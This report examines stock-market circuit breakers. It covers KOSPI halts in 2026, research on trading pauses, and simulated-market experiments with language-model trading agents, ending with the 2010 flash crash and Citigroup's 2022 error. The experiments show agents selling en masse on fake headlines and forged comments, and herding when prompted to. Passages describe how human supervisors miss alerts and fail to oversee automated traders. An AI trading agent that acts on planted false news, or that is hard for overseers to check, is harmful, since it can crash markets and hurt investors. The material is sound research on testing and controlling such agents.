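| 29 July | 12:31 p.m. | Doubts about spending on AI | – |
| 15 October | – | – | Closed more than 7% down, rose 2.1% the next day |
| 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | Fall in US technology shares after the midterm elections | Limits on program selling at 9:34 a.m. |

The usual count of eight halts by the end of July is probably one too low. The Korea Times called the halt on 29 July the eighth of the year, but a Korean news report, 뉴스토마토's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026), had already called the halt on 28 July the eighth, which makes the one on 29 July the ninth. In November, The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counted ten. The halt on 15 October, reported in the headline of 이 (2026), *서킷브레이커 딛고 코스피 5700선 회복… 外人은 9일째 ‘팔자’*, would bring the total to eleven. All these counts cover only 20-minute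 halts of the main market, not shorter limits on program trading.

After trading resumed, the index sometimes fell further and sometimes recovered. On 23 June it was down 8.07% when the halt began (뉴스토마토, *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커…올해 네번째 발동*, 2026) and closed almost 10% down, with foreign investors and institutions selling a net total of more than 11 trillion won of shares (김, *코스피, 10% 급락한 8200선 마감... 올해 네 번째 서킷브레이커 발동*, 2026). On 7 July it recovered more than three percentage points before the close, according to a headline alongside 이데일리's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해만 6번째* (2026). It also recovered on 26 June and, slightly, on 15 October.

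Three recoveries after four halts are weak evidence that the halts helped. If the index were equally likely to close above or below the level at which trading stopped, chance alone would produce three or more recoveries in four 31% of the time. A useful test would compare these days with days when the KOSPI fell 7.5% and turned back, or with similar falls on exchanges that did not stop trading.

Prices showed no clear pattern in the days after a halt either. After the halt on 23 June, the index climbed back to 9,000 within two days, then fell far enough on the third to trigger another halt (김, 2026, *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커*). The halt on 28 July was followed by another the next day. The October halt was followed by the first rise in eight sessions (김, 2026, *코스피, 급락후 반발매수에 2.1%↑…8거래일만에 반등*). In earlier years, bargain hunters had often pushed prices up sharply the day after a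 halt, but 이데일리's *올해만 서킷브레이커 '7번'…잦은 발동에 기술적 반등도 힘 잃었나* (2026) reported that this pattern had changed by July 2026.

One explanation is that frequent halts no longer attract buyers. Investors may take a rare halt as a sign that prices have fallen unusually far, but after two halts in a week they may prefer to wait for a third. Another possible explanation is that the earlier halts interrupted brief panics, while those of 2026 interrupted a long reassessment of what chipmakers are worth. The KOSPI stood at about 9,100 before the halt of 23 June. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) puts it at 4,923 on the morning of 6 November, a 46% fall that a 20-minute halt could not have been expected to prevent.

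Korea has had many halts, but nobody seems to have published a study comparing them with similar days without a halt, so they provide little evidence so far about their effect.

Korean market professionals gave 최 explanations that involve machines but not AI agents: program trading (computer-placed orders for many shares at once), trading algorithms, derivatives, and funds that promise twice the daily return of a single share. Such funds have to sell after the share falls. For example, a fund with 100 billion won of investors' money would have 200 billion won of exposure to a chipmaker. If the share falls 8%, the fund loses 16 billion won, leaving 84 billion of investors' money and 184 billion of exposure. To get back to twice the investors' money, or 168 billion, it must sell 16 billion won of exposure by the end of the day.

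A halt doesn't remove the need for that sale, and a halt late in the day leaves less time to make it. On 23 June, trading could not resume until 2:53, 37 minutes before the 3:30 close. The shortage of time may have contributed to the further fall, although the sellers that day also had ordinary reasons to take profits.

Korea also has a rule, called a sidecar, that pauses the machines but lets people keep trading. When futures on the KOSPI 200 index fall at least 5% for a minute, the exchange suspends program selling for five minutes. A matching rule stops program buying after a sharp rise. By 1 July 2026, the exchange had used sidecars 29 times that year, 15 times to stop buying and 14 to stop selling. The previous record was 26 times in all of 2008.

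The sidecar is the nearest thing in a large market to a pause aimed at automated traders. It hasn't prevented full halts. On 28 July the exchange suspended program selling soon after the opening but still had to halt the whole market at 10:13. On 6 November it suspended program selling soon after trading had resumed from a full halt. The sidecar was still in frequent use on 23 November, when *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported the second in two sessions. These cases show that a five-minute pause in program trading can't stop a market from falling. As with the full halts, there is no comparison to show whether the falls would have been steeper without it.

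### What the studies agree on

| Study | Type of pause | Before the pause | After the pause | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Ready and Seguin | Halts in single New York shares, called by officials | Not tested | Volatility 50–115% higher than after similar moves without a halt | Good, though officials may have picked the bigger news |
| Goldstein and Kavajecz | US market-wide halts, 1997 | Signs of a rush to trade | Fewer orders left in the book | Weak, one day |
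| Jian and colleagues | Chinese market-wide halts, 2016 | Volatility steady, sudden jumps more likely | Not tested | Fair, with a comparison period but two days of halts |
| Wong and colleagues | The same halts | Returns accelerate | Not tested | Weak, two days |
| Wang and colleagues | The same halts | Signs of a magnet effect | Volatility higher | Weak, two days |
| US working group | Market-wide halts, March 2020 | No significant magnet effect | Calmer | Weak, four halts judged by the exchanges |
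| Dong and colleagues | Nine halts in six countries, March 2020 | Returns accelerate, but volume mostly falls | Not tested | Weak, only cases that ended in a halt |
| Chen and colleagues | US market-wide thresholds | Volatility rises as the threshold nears | Not tested | Fair, many days but hard to separate from the fall itself |
| Study of 3,271 European halts | Short automatic halts in single shares | Volatility eases | Not tested | Good, large sample |
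| ESMA | Short automatic halts in single shares | Not tested | Volatility lower, trading more expensive | Fair, large sample |
| Brogaard and Roshak | US price bands | Extreme moves rarer and smaller | Not tested separately | Strong, staged introduction |

Short automatic halts and price bands in single shares have the best results. The two strongest studies of them find no rush towards the limit, and one finds fewer extreme prices. The worst results come from market-wide rules under which a second halt would end trading for the day, in the US in 1997 and in China in 2016. No study with a good comparison group has found that a market-wide halt calms prices, but there have been too few of these halts to test this easily, so the lack of such a finding is only weak evidence against them.

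Lee, Ready and Seguin's result is the main exception to the favourable record of single-share halts. Unlike today's halts, the ones they studied were called by officials for news or order imbalances, with no published threshold for traders to watch. Those halts began with something traders could disagree about, whereas many modern halts begin when a large order meets a thin order book, a problem that can disappear as soon as other traders notice it.

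The length of the lockout may explain much of the remaining difference, because a trader facing a five-minute wait has little reason to sell early at a bad price. Studies of older price limits are consistent with this. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) found that prices accelerated towards the daily limit in Taiwan, where a share that reached the limit could not trade beyond it until the next day. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such acceleration in Spain, where reaching a limit started an auction of a few minutes.

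When trading in one share is halted, a fund that holds it and needs cash can sell its other holdings, and one that fears a further fall can sell index futures to offset the loss. A market-wide halt usually stops trading in linked futures too, which removes both options and gives investors more reason to sell beforehand.

Traders can also anticipate a market-wide halt more easily than a halt in a single share. The 7% threshold stays fixed all day, so everyone can watch the index approach it for hours. A single share's price band moves with the price, so a seller can often stay inside it by trading more slowly. Rushing to sell before a halt is self-defeating because it pushes the price to the edge of the band.

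## How AI agents behave in market experiments

The halts in those studies interrupted people and trading algorithms. AI agents might rush towards a threshold more or less than either, and no exchange yet has enough of them trading to show which. Experiments in simulated markets offer some evidence, and they avoid the main problem with studying real halts because a researcher can put the same agents through the same shock with and without a pause.

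Most of these experiments are about herding. Language models seem to herd much more because they respond alike to the same signal than because they follow one another.

### Following the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested AI agents with an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. Traders deal in an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and can receive a private signal, white for good or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. Before learning the colour, traders state what they would do in either case, so the researchers can tell whether the signal affects the decision. One trader then trades, and a computerised dealer adjusts the price, which starts at 50.

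In one version of the experiment, the dealer knows that the traders have real information, so the price keeps up with what each trade reveals and traders always do best by following their own signals. In the other version, the dealer thinks there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to the asset, so the price lags. After several purchases, even a trader with a bad signal can then profit by following the herd and buying.

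Hansen and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, used four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The table gives the average across the models. Hansen and Lee estimated how the professionals' decisions split between trading with and against the crowd, because the original results did not include this.

| Decision | Professionals, price keeps up | AI agents, price keeps up | Professionals, price lags | AI agents, price lags |
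|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal, good or bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, stay out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Trade with the crowd whatever the signal | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trade against the crowd whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Anything else, mostly not trading | 21% | 0.1% | 20% | 0% |

The agents never herded, but this is not reassuring, because they missed every opportunity to do so profitably. When the price lagged, herding would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions.

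In an example from the longer 2026 version of Hansen and Lee's paper, the price had reached only 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 ignored those trades, reasoned that a bad signal left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, valued it at 30 and chose to sell. For a trader who knows that others have real information, each purchase multiplies the odds of a high value by about 2.26, and each sale divides them by the same amount. Three more purchases than sales put the odds at 11.5 to 1. A bad signal cuts them to 4.9 to 1, which makes the asset worth about 83, so the agent should have bought at 62.

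An agent that pays so little attention to other traders will not sell just because they are selling, which would help in a panic. But this inattention comes from a mistake in reasoning, and firms will presumably try to train their agents out of mistakes that cost money.

Hansen and Lee told some agents to act as finance professionals trained to maximise their firm's profits, and varied the prize from nothing to £1 million per unit of the experiment's currency. This made little difference, and the agents still followed their own signals. They changed only when the prompt told them, round by round, that following the herd was the best choice. They then herded in 47% of decisions when the price lagged, although herding would have been profitable in 82%, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, while Nova Pro never did.

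This experiment tested obedience more than profit-seeking, because the prompt contained the answer. Nobody could give an agent that answer in a real market. But a firm that trained its agents on past profits might still unintentionally teach them to herd.

Colour also affected the agents' decisions. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, 51% of decisions in the lagging market followed the signal, compared with 99% when green meant good. In a quarter of decisions, agents did the opposite of what the signal implied. Claude 3.5 made these errors, getting every decision wrong. Its successor, Claude 3.7, gave similar results whatever the colours. A finding about one model may not hold for its next version, and newer models have since replaced all four.

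The biggest obstacle to applying these results to a real crash is that the signals were private. If 100 agents each receive a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong. If all 100 interpret the same news report in the same way, with the same 70% accuracy, they are all wrong together 30% of the time, though each would still count as following its own signal. Hansen and Lee recognise that using AI to interpret information could make markets move together more.

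### Bubbles and instructions

Markets of AI traders were also calmer than human markets in other experiments. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a classic set-up in which traders know what an asset is worth, yet people usually push its price far above that value before it crashes. Markets of language models did not reliably produce large bubbles. The models' strategies also varied less than people's, which is good for prices only if the shared strategy is sound. Hansen and Lee mention a similar study by Muntoni (2025), in which prices were steadier with AI traders than with people, but the result depended on the instructions and on how much randomness the model's settings allowed.

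The models do worse when they have to discover a price by trading with each other. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both announce prices, and human traders tend to settle near the price that balances supply and demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that markets of language models settled near that price less well than human ones, with large differences between models. This would fit Hansen and Lee's finding that agents neglect what other people's trades reveal. A reopening auction after a halt requires traders to learn from the market, which is a different skill from calculating a known value.

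Instructions that specify a strategy strongly affect how an agent trades. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira set up a simulated stock market and told agents to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers. They kept to their roles even when this lost them money. An owner who writes "sell when prices fall" into an agent's instructions should therefore expect it to sell into a crash, even if the underlying model trades steadily in laboratory experiments. A supervisor trying to predict what an agent will do after a halt may learn more from its instructions than from its past profits.

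### Responding alike

Hansen and Lee's agents had different information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, instead gave seven models the same descriptions of 64 market situations and recorded how much each would buy or sell. They removed the part of each order that was a sensible response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. They then compared what remained, which might reflect recent price trends, analysts' opinions or habits from training.

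The remainders were more alike for pairs of models that scored higher on general ability tests. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Two strong models from different providers had more similar remainders than two weak models from the same provider.

This matters because independent errors cancel out in a large group, while shared errors do not:

variance of the average order = variance of one agent's order × [(1 − correlation) ÷ number of agents + correlation]

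Here "order" means only the part of an order that the price gap does not explain. Ross and colleagues put the variance at 0.021 for one model and estimated that it cannot fall below 0.010 however many models trade, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models. The variance would be 0.011 with ten agents as alike as these models, compared with 0.002 with ten independent agents. Adding a thousand more of the similar agents would hardly reduce it.

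The link with ability is less certain than the correlation itself. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Weaker models may also look less alike because their answers are more random, though Ross and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging five answers to each question.

The next experiment used a market with one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. In each run, one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash) replaced some or all of a group of traders who bought and sold at random. With sound information, the price followed the true value more closely as the agents' share of the market grew. When only agents traded, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1. The agents' similarity helped because they all tried to trade in the right direction.

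In another set of runs, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the fair value on its screen was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the price is 100 and the screen correctly shows a value of 120. An agent that accepts the comments will value the asset at 92 to 96, so it will sell when it should buy. The error grew with the agents' share of the market, until it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

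| Model | Share of orders in the right direction, mixed comments | The same, false comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

The most capable of the three models did worst, as the paper's title suggests, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Sonnet also followed the true value least closely when information was sound, because it placed smaller orders. The evidence that shared false information does damage is stronger, but the test was severe. The false comments were unanimous, reached every trader and never stopped, and no trader could check them.

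### Whether it helps to mix models

If similar models are the danger, regulators could encourage firms to buy models from more suppliers. Ross and colleagues' results and other simulations suggest that this would help less than one might hope.

In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) put five agents from each of three model families into a simulated market and changed only the presentation of a company's announcement. When the text explained a round of layoffs, agents using Mistral models traded at 75% of opportunities, up from 14%, and their share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57%. A regulator counting the installed models would have seen three equal groups, even though one group sent most of the orders.

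In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage savings for many clients. The agents follow programmed rules, but Kohli set the similarity of their opinions at about the level Ross and colleagues had measured. One provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. With shares that unequal, the opinions of millions of clients' agents vary only as much as those of two independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors to only 3.5.

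Yet in Kohli's model, spreading clients across providers made almost no difference to the worst market-wide falls. Agents with a shared opinion mostly moved money from one share to another. They sold shares across the whole market when automatic safety rules required it, for instance when volatility rose or a client had lost more than 15%. Every agent checked these rules daily against the same data. The worst falls were 63% smaller when Kohli varied the rules' settings, spread sales over several days and added a circuit breaker that responded to how much the agents were trading.

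This result is partly due to the simulation's design. Kohli's agents make small changes around a fixed mix of shares and cash, so a shared opinion can hardly make them sell everything, though agents with more freedom might. Every run also includes a 7% market-wide circuit breaker, so the simulation cannot show what would happen without one.

### The same crash with and without a pause

The closest thing to a direct test of a halt is *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, by the computer security researchers Wang and Saxena (2026). They first asked three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) what they would do with 300 shares of a company. In some cases, the models also saw an unsourced headline saying that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models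 sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

Without the headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold after a fall.

Wang and Saxena also replayed real hoaxes. All three models sold after reading a fake press release that cut $2.2 billion from Emulex's market value in 2000. Two other hoaxes were a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna nearly always held its shares after these two, and usually said the news needed confirmation. Gemini often recognised the 2013 hoax when the tweet named Barack Obama, and sold in only 28% of cases. Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the tweet said "the President" instead. A firm that tests its agent on famous hoaxes may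 therefore learn only that the model remembers them.

Wang and Saxena then fed these answers into a simulated market for a single stock with a true value of $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders knew the true value and bought when the price fell below it. The market was tested with three shocks: the fake headline, a small sell-off and a large one about the size of the 2010 flash crash. One set of runs included the five-minute US trading pause for single stocks.

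| Average deepest fall, agents using DeepSeek's answers | Fake headline | Small sell-off | Large sell-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, each stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, all need a second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
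| 400 agents, automatic freeze on their orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

In the large sell-off, trading paused twice per run, and the pauses removed just over half of the extra fall in price the agents had caused. This is the best evidence so far that a pause can steady a market with AI traders. But the outside seller also had to stop during the pauses, which may explain some of the benefit. The buyers were unusually dependable too, since they always knew what the share was worth and a halt could not frighten them.

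After the fake headline, the pause did not start in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, and the price band moved down with the price. If a price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its five-minute average is still about $96.80. That puts the bottom of the band just under $92, so the price reaches it only as the selling ends. Wang and Saxena did not test the market-wide 7% rule, whose threshold does not move with the price. If the share had represented a whole index, that rule would probably have stopped many of these crashes partway.

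The automatic freeze on the agents' orders worked much better than the exchange's pause. After an unusually sharp fall within one minute, it blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes, without input from the model. Other traders can continue, as under South Korea's sidecar. However, the freeze had a much faster trigger than the exchange's pause, so the comparison does not show that stopping only the agents is better than stopping everyone.

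It also produced false alarms. In an hour with no shock, it halted a market of 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times on average. At that rate, there would be about 16 halts in a trading day. A supervisor who had to review each halt would probably soon stop reading the alerts, as Knight's staff did.

Timing mattered more than the mix of models. With 400 agents split equally among the three models, the market still crashed after the headline in every run. When all 400 used DeepSeek's answers but made decisions at different intervals, between one and ten minutes, it crashed in only 13% of runs. Faster agents made the large sell-off worse, with a fall of 35.9% when they made decisions every minute instead of every four. Kohli, using a very different model, also found that spreading out the agents' trades helped.

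Four hundred agents, holding $12 million of shares between them, can move this market because it is thin. Causing the same crash in a deeper market takes proportionally more agents, and 1,500 were enough in a market five times as deep. Wang and Saxena report that the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. However, those accounts do not all hold the same stock or use the same model.

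### What nobody has tested

The agents in Wang and Saxena's market did not know about the exchange's pause because their prompt never mentioned it, so they had no reason to sell before it began. During a pause, their orders waited in a queue. No published experiment appears to have told AI traders that a pause was near, or stopped them and let them reconsider.

Breeden has said that the central banks' simulations could look at circuit breakers, so these banks may be the first to study how AI agents behave around them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) page *Project Logos* (2026), last updated in June, lists the work as ongoing and gives no results. The team plans to compare language-model agents with rule-based ones as portfolio managers. According to a BIS poster, it will look for what makes agents act alike, examine whether they amplify stress, and explore ways to influence their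 behaviour. A simulation of portfolio choices would have to follow the market minute by minute to detect a rush to trade before a halt.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. It needs the same agents and the same shock in four versions of one market.

| | Agents have not heard of a halt rule | Agents know that trading halts after a 7% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Trading never halts | Ordinary selling in a crash | Extra selling caused by expecting a halt |
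| Trading halts after a 7% fall | Effect of the interruption alone | Both effects, as in a real market |

A real exchange could not run the version in which agents expect a halt that never comes. That version would separate the magnet effect from ordinary selling, which is necessary because DeepSeek's agents sell more as prices fall even when they don't know of any threshold.

The agents would also need a reason to rush. A researcher could give them the position of the fund described earlier, which has to sell within the hour. With the index at 940, an agent that calculates correctly should wait when daily volatility is 3% and sell when it is 4.5%. If most agents sold in both cases, or in neither, the theory would predict their behaviour poorly.

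An experiment could give some agents a correction to false news during a trading halt, let others reconsider the same information, and have the rest do nothing. Some runs should also include a person who can read the agents' logs and has 15 minutes to decide which agents to stop. The experiments so far include no such person and all study prices, so they provide almost no evidence on whether a pause helps people understand and change what the agents are doing.

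### What this means for a pause

The results give some support to the case for market-wide pauses. Agents can turn a harmless rumour into a crash within minutes, and an interruption can limit the damage. Interruptions can also help when the news is true. When the share's value really fell by 8% in Wang and Saxena's market, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value. With both the freeze and the loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

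There is no direct evidence yet that pauses provoke selling among AI traders. Hansen and Lee's agents took so little notice of one another that a race to sell first seems unlikely among them. But the same agents changed their behaviour when told that herding was profitable, and an agent instructed to avoid being caught in a halt would probably try to sell early.

The case for firm-level controls is strongest when judged by their effect on prices, provided the firm chooses the right control. Limits that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss prevented most of the harm. Limits that sold the agent's shares at the same point set off the kind of joint selling that Hall had warned of, and caused prices to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The simulation favors firm-level controls in one respect, because its main buyers are not AI agents and stay in the market when the agents stop.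 Stopping the agents would do more harm in a market that relied on them to buy.

A pause helps with the shared errors that Ross and colleagues studied only if something corrects them before trading resumes. Suppose 400 agents have read a forged report and the market halts for 15 minutes. If the report is still the only news when trading resumes, agents that have not yet sold will have no new reason to hold their shares and will probably sell. Models like Luna, which sometimes wait for confirmation, might use the time well if a denial appeared. DeepSeek's agents would need somebody to show them the denial.

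The correction would also have to reach nearly all the agents. Wang and Saxena tested a safeguard that made agents ignore the headline unless a second source confirmed it, then let it fail for some agents. The market still crashed in 88% of runs when the safeguard failed for half of 400 agents, and in at least 80% when it failed for a quarter of 800. In both cases about 200 agents still accepted the false report, which was enough to crash a market of that size.

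## What people can do during a halt

People have to get a correction to hundreds of agents within 15 minutes, but the experiments with AI traders did not include people. Real incidents are better evidence of what people can do. Regulators reconstructed two of them almost minute by minute: the US flash crash of 6 May 2010 and a trading error at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

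Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, investigated the flash crash together. Their findings, dated 30 September 2010, are the main document in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* and begin with one large sale.

At 2:32 p.m., with shares already falling on worries about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the company's algorithm aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of that size, in which people placed some of the orders, had taken the company more than five hours.

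Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold few positions for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, mostly to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the fund company's algorithm sold faster.

Other buyers were disappearing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official, put the waiting buy orders at about 100,000 contracts in the morning, 15,000 at 2:40 and 1,000 some four minutes later. The orders closest to the current price held steady for most of the afternoon while those further away dwindled, so a person watching the best bid and offer would have noticed little before the price fell 5% in five minutes.

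At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered the 5% in about ten minutes.

### What a five-second halt can do

In five seconds a person can notice that a price has frozen, but can't find out why or phone anyone. The halt helped programs instead. The exchange built the rule, called Stop Logic, to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders, which become sales automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale lowers the price and can set off the next. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the exchange accepts new orders during the halt and can match them with the waiting stop-loss orders.

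Suppose sellers of 3,000 contracts face buyers for only 1,000. If trading continues, the sellers fill those buyers' orders at once and the price drops until others respond. If trading stops and programs add buy orders for another 2,500, all 3,000 contracts can sell near the last price. This is much like Greenwald and Stein's auction, except that none of the buyers needs time to think.

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the halt with bringing in the orders that led to the rally. It has an interest in praising its own rule, and one halt can't prove much. Prices had dropped 5% with no news to explain the drop, so bargain-hunting programs might have started buying a few seconds later anyway. Still, CME's explanation fits the trading records. In *The Flash Crash*, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues describe a large but short-lived imbalance between investors who wanted to sell and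 those who wanted to buy, and a five-second halt can help when a shortage of buyers is about to end.

The halt did not affect the algorithm at the centre of the fall. Berman notes that the program sold about half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering. It kept selling under the same instructions until 2:51. Its owner may have been watching and content to let it continue, but nobody had time to decide that during the halt. People outside the company did not understand the program's role either, and the regulators' preliminary report, 12 days later, contained no real explanation.

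People had chosen the halt's trigger and length in advance, which is a form of human control, but only over the exchange's rule. Nobody reviewed what the selling program was doing and changed it, so prices steadied without human oversight.

The gap between the best bid and offer soon returned to normal, but FIA reports that far fewer orders were waiting than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* adds that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second halt had worked well but might be too short if major news had moved the market. In that case, missing orders would have been only part of the problem, because buyers would also have had to work out what shares were now worth.

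### What people did with more time

Individual shares fell hardest after the futures had begun to recover. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so staff could look at the market before restarting them. These private pauses resemble what supporters of human oversight want for AI agents, and the SEC asked people how they had used them. Teams of 20 or more staff spent that summer on the interviews, holding three or four a day at the peak.

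Traders said they didn't know whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade on wrong data, and they didn't necessarily want to trade even if the data were right. They were also reaching their limits on losses and positions. According to the joint report, some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet, and some worried that exchanges might later cancel one side of a pair of trades. Many traders cut back or stopped trading.

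Some shares traded at a cent because so many buyers had gone. Procter & Gamble was down 23% one minute and 36% the next, then rose more than 25% in five minutes. Berman found it remarkable that the whole market could not supply $25 million to buy the company's shares at a 23% discount.

The people in these firms had the authority to act and controls that worked, but they lacked information. Without it, leaving the market was the safe and defensible choice for each firm, though it made the fall worse for everyone else.

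Berman partly blamed timing. The firms' pauses started at different moments and worked in different ways, so some traders had left while others were still selling. A common halt would at least have brought them back at the same time. People who argue for stopping only the faulty trader tend to overlook this advantage of market-wide halts. Here, the firms' safeguards could clash even if no trader was faulty.

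The most effective human decision of the day came that evening, after the market had closed, when the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their 2:40 level. Staff had time to compare prices across markets and settle on one cut-off, even though they did not yet know what had caused the trades.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In 2010 people stopped trading because they lacked information. In 2022 a Citigroup trader had the information on screen but went ahead with the trade, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The FCA regulates financial conduct in the UK, and the PRA oversees the soundness of its banks.

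On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the order's value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over the shares of 349 companies.

| Time | What happened |
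|---|---|
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the warnings and confirms the order |
| 08:56:40 | An algorithm starts to sell |
| About 09:01 | An index of European shares is just over 4% down |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order, after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A monitoring team emails the desk covering for the usual supervisors |
| About 13:30 | The monitoring team follows up, having had no reply |

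The order system showed 711 warnings in one window, with 18 visible at a time. At two seconds each, reading them all would have taken almost 24 minutes. Most were about single shares, and the list mixed orders the system had already blocked with orders the trader could still send. The trader could use one button to override all the warnings that traders were allowed to override, without scrolling down first.

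The most useful warning should have shown the order's total value, but a data feed was down, so it showed a message that the system couldn't find the figure. The same fault had made another box show minus 58 million, which looked like the sale the trader intended. A last window then showed the correct total for what remained of the order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. Citigroup had given the trader so many warnings to dismiss that one more click may have felt routine, though the notices don't establish why the trader missed the figure.

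Supervisors did no better. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it usually looked after outside clients. The covering desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds but didn't pass them on. As shares fell, its staff phoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why, and didn't at first connect the fall with their own firm. The separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

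Citigroup had a similar problem in May 2018. According to the PRA, staff did not notice an alert about a rejected sell order until after a closing auction, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The alert system listed messages one after another without ranking them by size or urgency.

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the $444 billion. Limits that the trader couldn't override blocked $248 billion, the next system rejected $7 billion, and further checks suspended $163 billion once selling had begun. The algorithm was also spreading the sales over the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the rest. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million.

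Even these controls had gaps that somebody could have closed when markets were calm. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of such orders since 2013, and the same limit in London would have stopped the whole order. Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

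The trader missed the mistake despite 711 warnings, but eventually found it by comparing the position on the firm's risk screen with the expected one. The screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that gained when shares rose. Instead, it showed a rapidly growing $800 million position that gained when shares fell.

A 15-minute market-wide halt at 09:01 might have helped here, because the trader could have found and cancelled the order before trading resumed at 09:16. The monitoring team's email would still have arrived 15 minutes too late.

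### Supervising machines in a hurry

Experiments suggest that the mistakes at Citigroup could happen at other firms. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight while doing other tasks. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate instruments they could see contradicted it.

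In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (2017), Michael Kirchler and colleagues asked more than 1,700 people in three countries to choose between sure amounts and gambles. Some had to answer within seven seconds, and others had to wait before answering. Those in a hurry took more risks to avoid a loss. A supervisor whose agent has just lost money might likewise gamble on leaving it running. But a 15-minute halt gives the supervisor much more time than seven seconds, and they may feel differently about losing an employer's money than about losing their own.

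Neither experiment tested professional traders supervising AI agents. The students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment had no career at stake, and a trained risk manager should do better. But training offers weak protection if the manager sees a real emergency once a year and dismisses routine warnings every day.

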